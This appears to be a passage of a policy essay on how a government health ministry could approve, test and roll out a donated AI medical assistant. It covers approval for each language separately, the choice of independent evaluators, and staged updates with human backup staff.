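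The best version of the third rule would approve the assistant separately for each language, as the EU approves countries separately for each type of waste. The ministry could then launch in the main language and test the smaller one for a year. This prevents more errors than a 12-month wait, whether or not the assistant is harmful. It is also better than launching everywhere immediately if the chance of harm in the smaller language is more than about one in five.

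The supplier's home government is a poor choice to judge the proof. The American Commerce Department promotes AI exports, has cut off foreign users once, and has no special knowledge of the smaller language. Local doctors could judge the medical answers, and a foreign safety institute with no stake in the sale could provide test results on misuse and security. The company should pay for the tests, because otherwise the poorest ministries would wait longest.

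The figures give every misdiagnosis equal weight and leave out rare disasters. A single bad update could mislead every clinic in the country on the same day, whereas human clinicians mostly make their mistakes separately. The ministry should try each new version in a few clinics before the rest receive it, and keep staff who can work without the AI. If the company will not let the ministry delay an update, the ministry has a good reason to refuse the gift.
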